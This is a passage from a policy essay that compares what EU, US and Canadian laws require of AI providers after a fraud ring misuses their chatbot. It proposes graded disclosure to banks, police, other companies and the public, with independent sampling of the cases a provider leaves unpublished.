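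In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. An audit could examine how a company handles misuse, but it would not require the company to warn the banks.

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI safety group, said the bill's effect would depend on the details. The government's summary lists no duty to call the police, and so no deadline for reporting and no recipient for reports.

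British Columbia welcomed the online safety bill in June but was disappointed that it did not go further, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September, Sharma, the province's attorney general, asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to hold AI to account, The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports. Days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant a new law or the existing bill, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says* (2026). None of these proposals is aimed at fraud.

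### The fraud ring under each law

| Law | Keep a record? | Tell anyone? | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | No special duty to keep the chats | The ring, if the chatbot counts as hosting | At most, as part of a yearly count |
| EU AI Act and code | Only if this is a serious incident | Arguably the AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No | No |
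| Canada's Bill C-34, if passed | No known duty for fraud | No known duty for fraud | No known duty for fraud |

If the provider bans five accounts, deletes the conversations on its usual schedule and tells none of the 60 victims, it has probably broken none of these laws. A court could still find it negligent, and the provider would have to keep anything covered by an order to preserve evidence.

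By contrast, an American bank that noticed the same ring would generally have to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury within 30 days, or 60 if it had no suspect. Banks must keep the report and its supporting documents for five years and may not tell the customer about it. The law protects them from lawsuits over the report, which the public never sees. Lawmakers could copy parts of this system for AI providers, but they should be careful with the dollar threshold, because a chatbot company sees only what people write about money and can't watch it leave an account as a bank can.

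### Different details for different people

The law leaves most of the choice to the provider, so the provider needs a plan with more options than silence or a public announcement. Under *graded disclosure*, the provider gives full evidence to a few people, methods to other companies, a summary to the public, and further details after a delay. For the fraud ring, it might look like this.

| Recipient | What the provider shares | When |
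|---|---|---|
| The dating site and banks | False profiles, web domains and receiving accounts | The same day, as far as the law allows |
| Police | An outline at first, then conversations and payment records if they have legal authority | Within days |
| Other AI companies | How the ring ran its accounts and disguised its requests | Within two weeks |
| The public | The scam's tactics, the number of accounts and victims, estimated losses and the provider's confidence | Within two months |
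| The public, later | Old indicators, the model's mistakes and what the provider changed | After a year |

The dating site can remove the profiles without reading anyone's romantic messages or waiting for investigators to finish the attribution. A recipient that leaks can reveal only the part it received. Indicators that are too sensitive to publish during an investigation can go into the last instalment, which would answer some of the criticism Anthropic received in November 2025.

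This takes work, because someone has to prepare several versions, keep the contact list up to date and remember to publish the last instalment after everyone has moved on to newer cases. A small dating site may have no security contact. Delay also helps only if the company commits to a date, because a promise to publish later is easy to forget.

The most serious objection is that the provider still decides what anyone learns, because it chooses which cases to share, who receives them and what to leave out. It could describe how clever the ring was in the public summary and move the model's failures into the confidential version, and nobody outside would notice. It also has more reason to warn people about a competitor copying its model than about a fraud that embarrasses it. A tidy system of grades might even make selective silence look more responsible than it is.

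Fixed rules would reduce a provider's freedom to choose what it discloses. The provider could commit in advance to publishing every case above a certain estimated loss, stating how many cases it has withheld, and releasing the withheld details after a year unless someone outside the company agrees to an extension.

An independent reviewer could also read a random sample of the cases that the provider didn't publish. Suppose 1 per cent of a large number of unpublished investigations were serious enough to deserve a public report. The chance that a reviewer who reads 300 of them finds none is

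0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so 300 cases would be enough to make systematic concealment on that scale risky. The check works only for cases that the company bothered to investigate. Among ordinary bans, serious misuse may be as rare as one account in 10,000, and the reviewer would then have to read about 30,000 of them for the same assurance.
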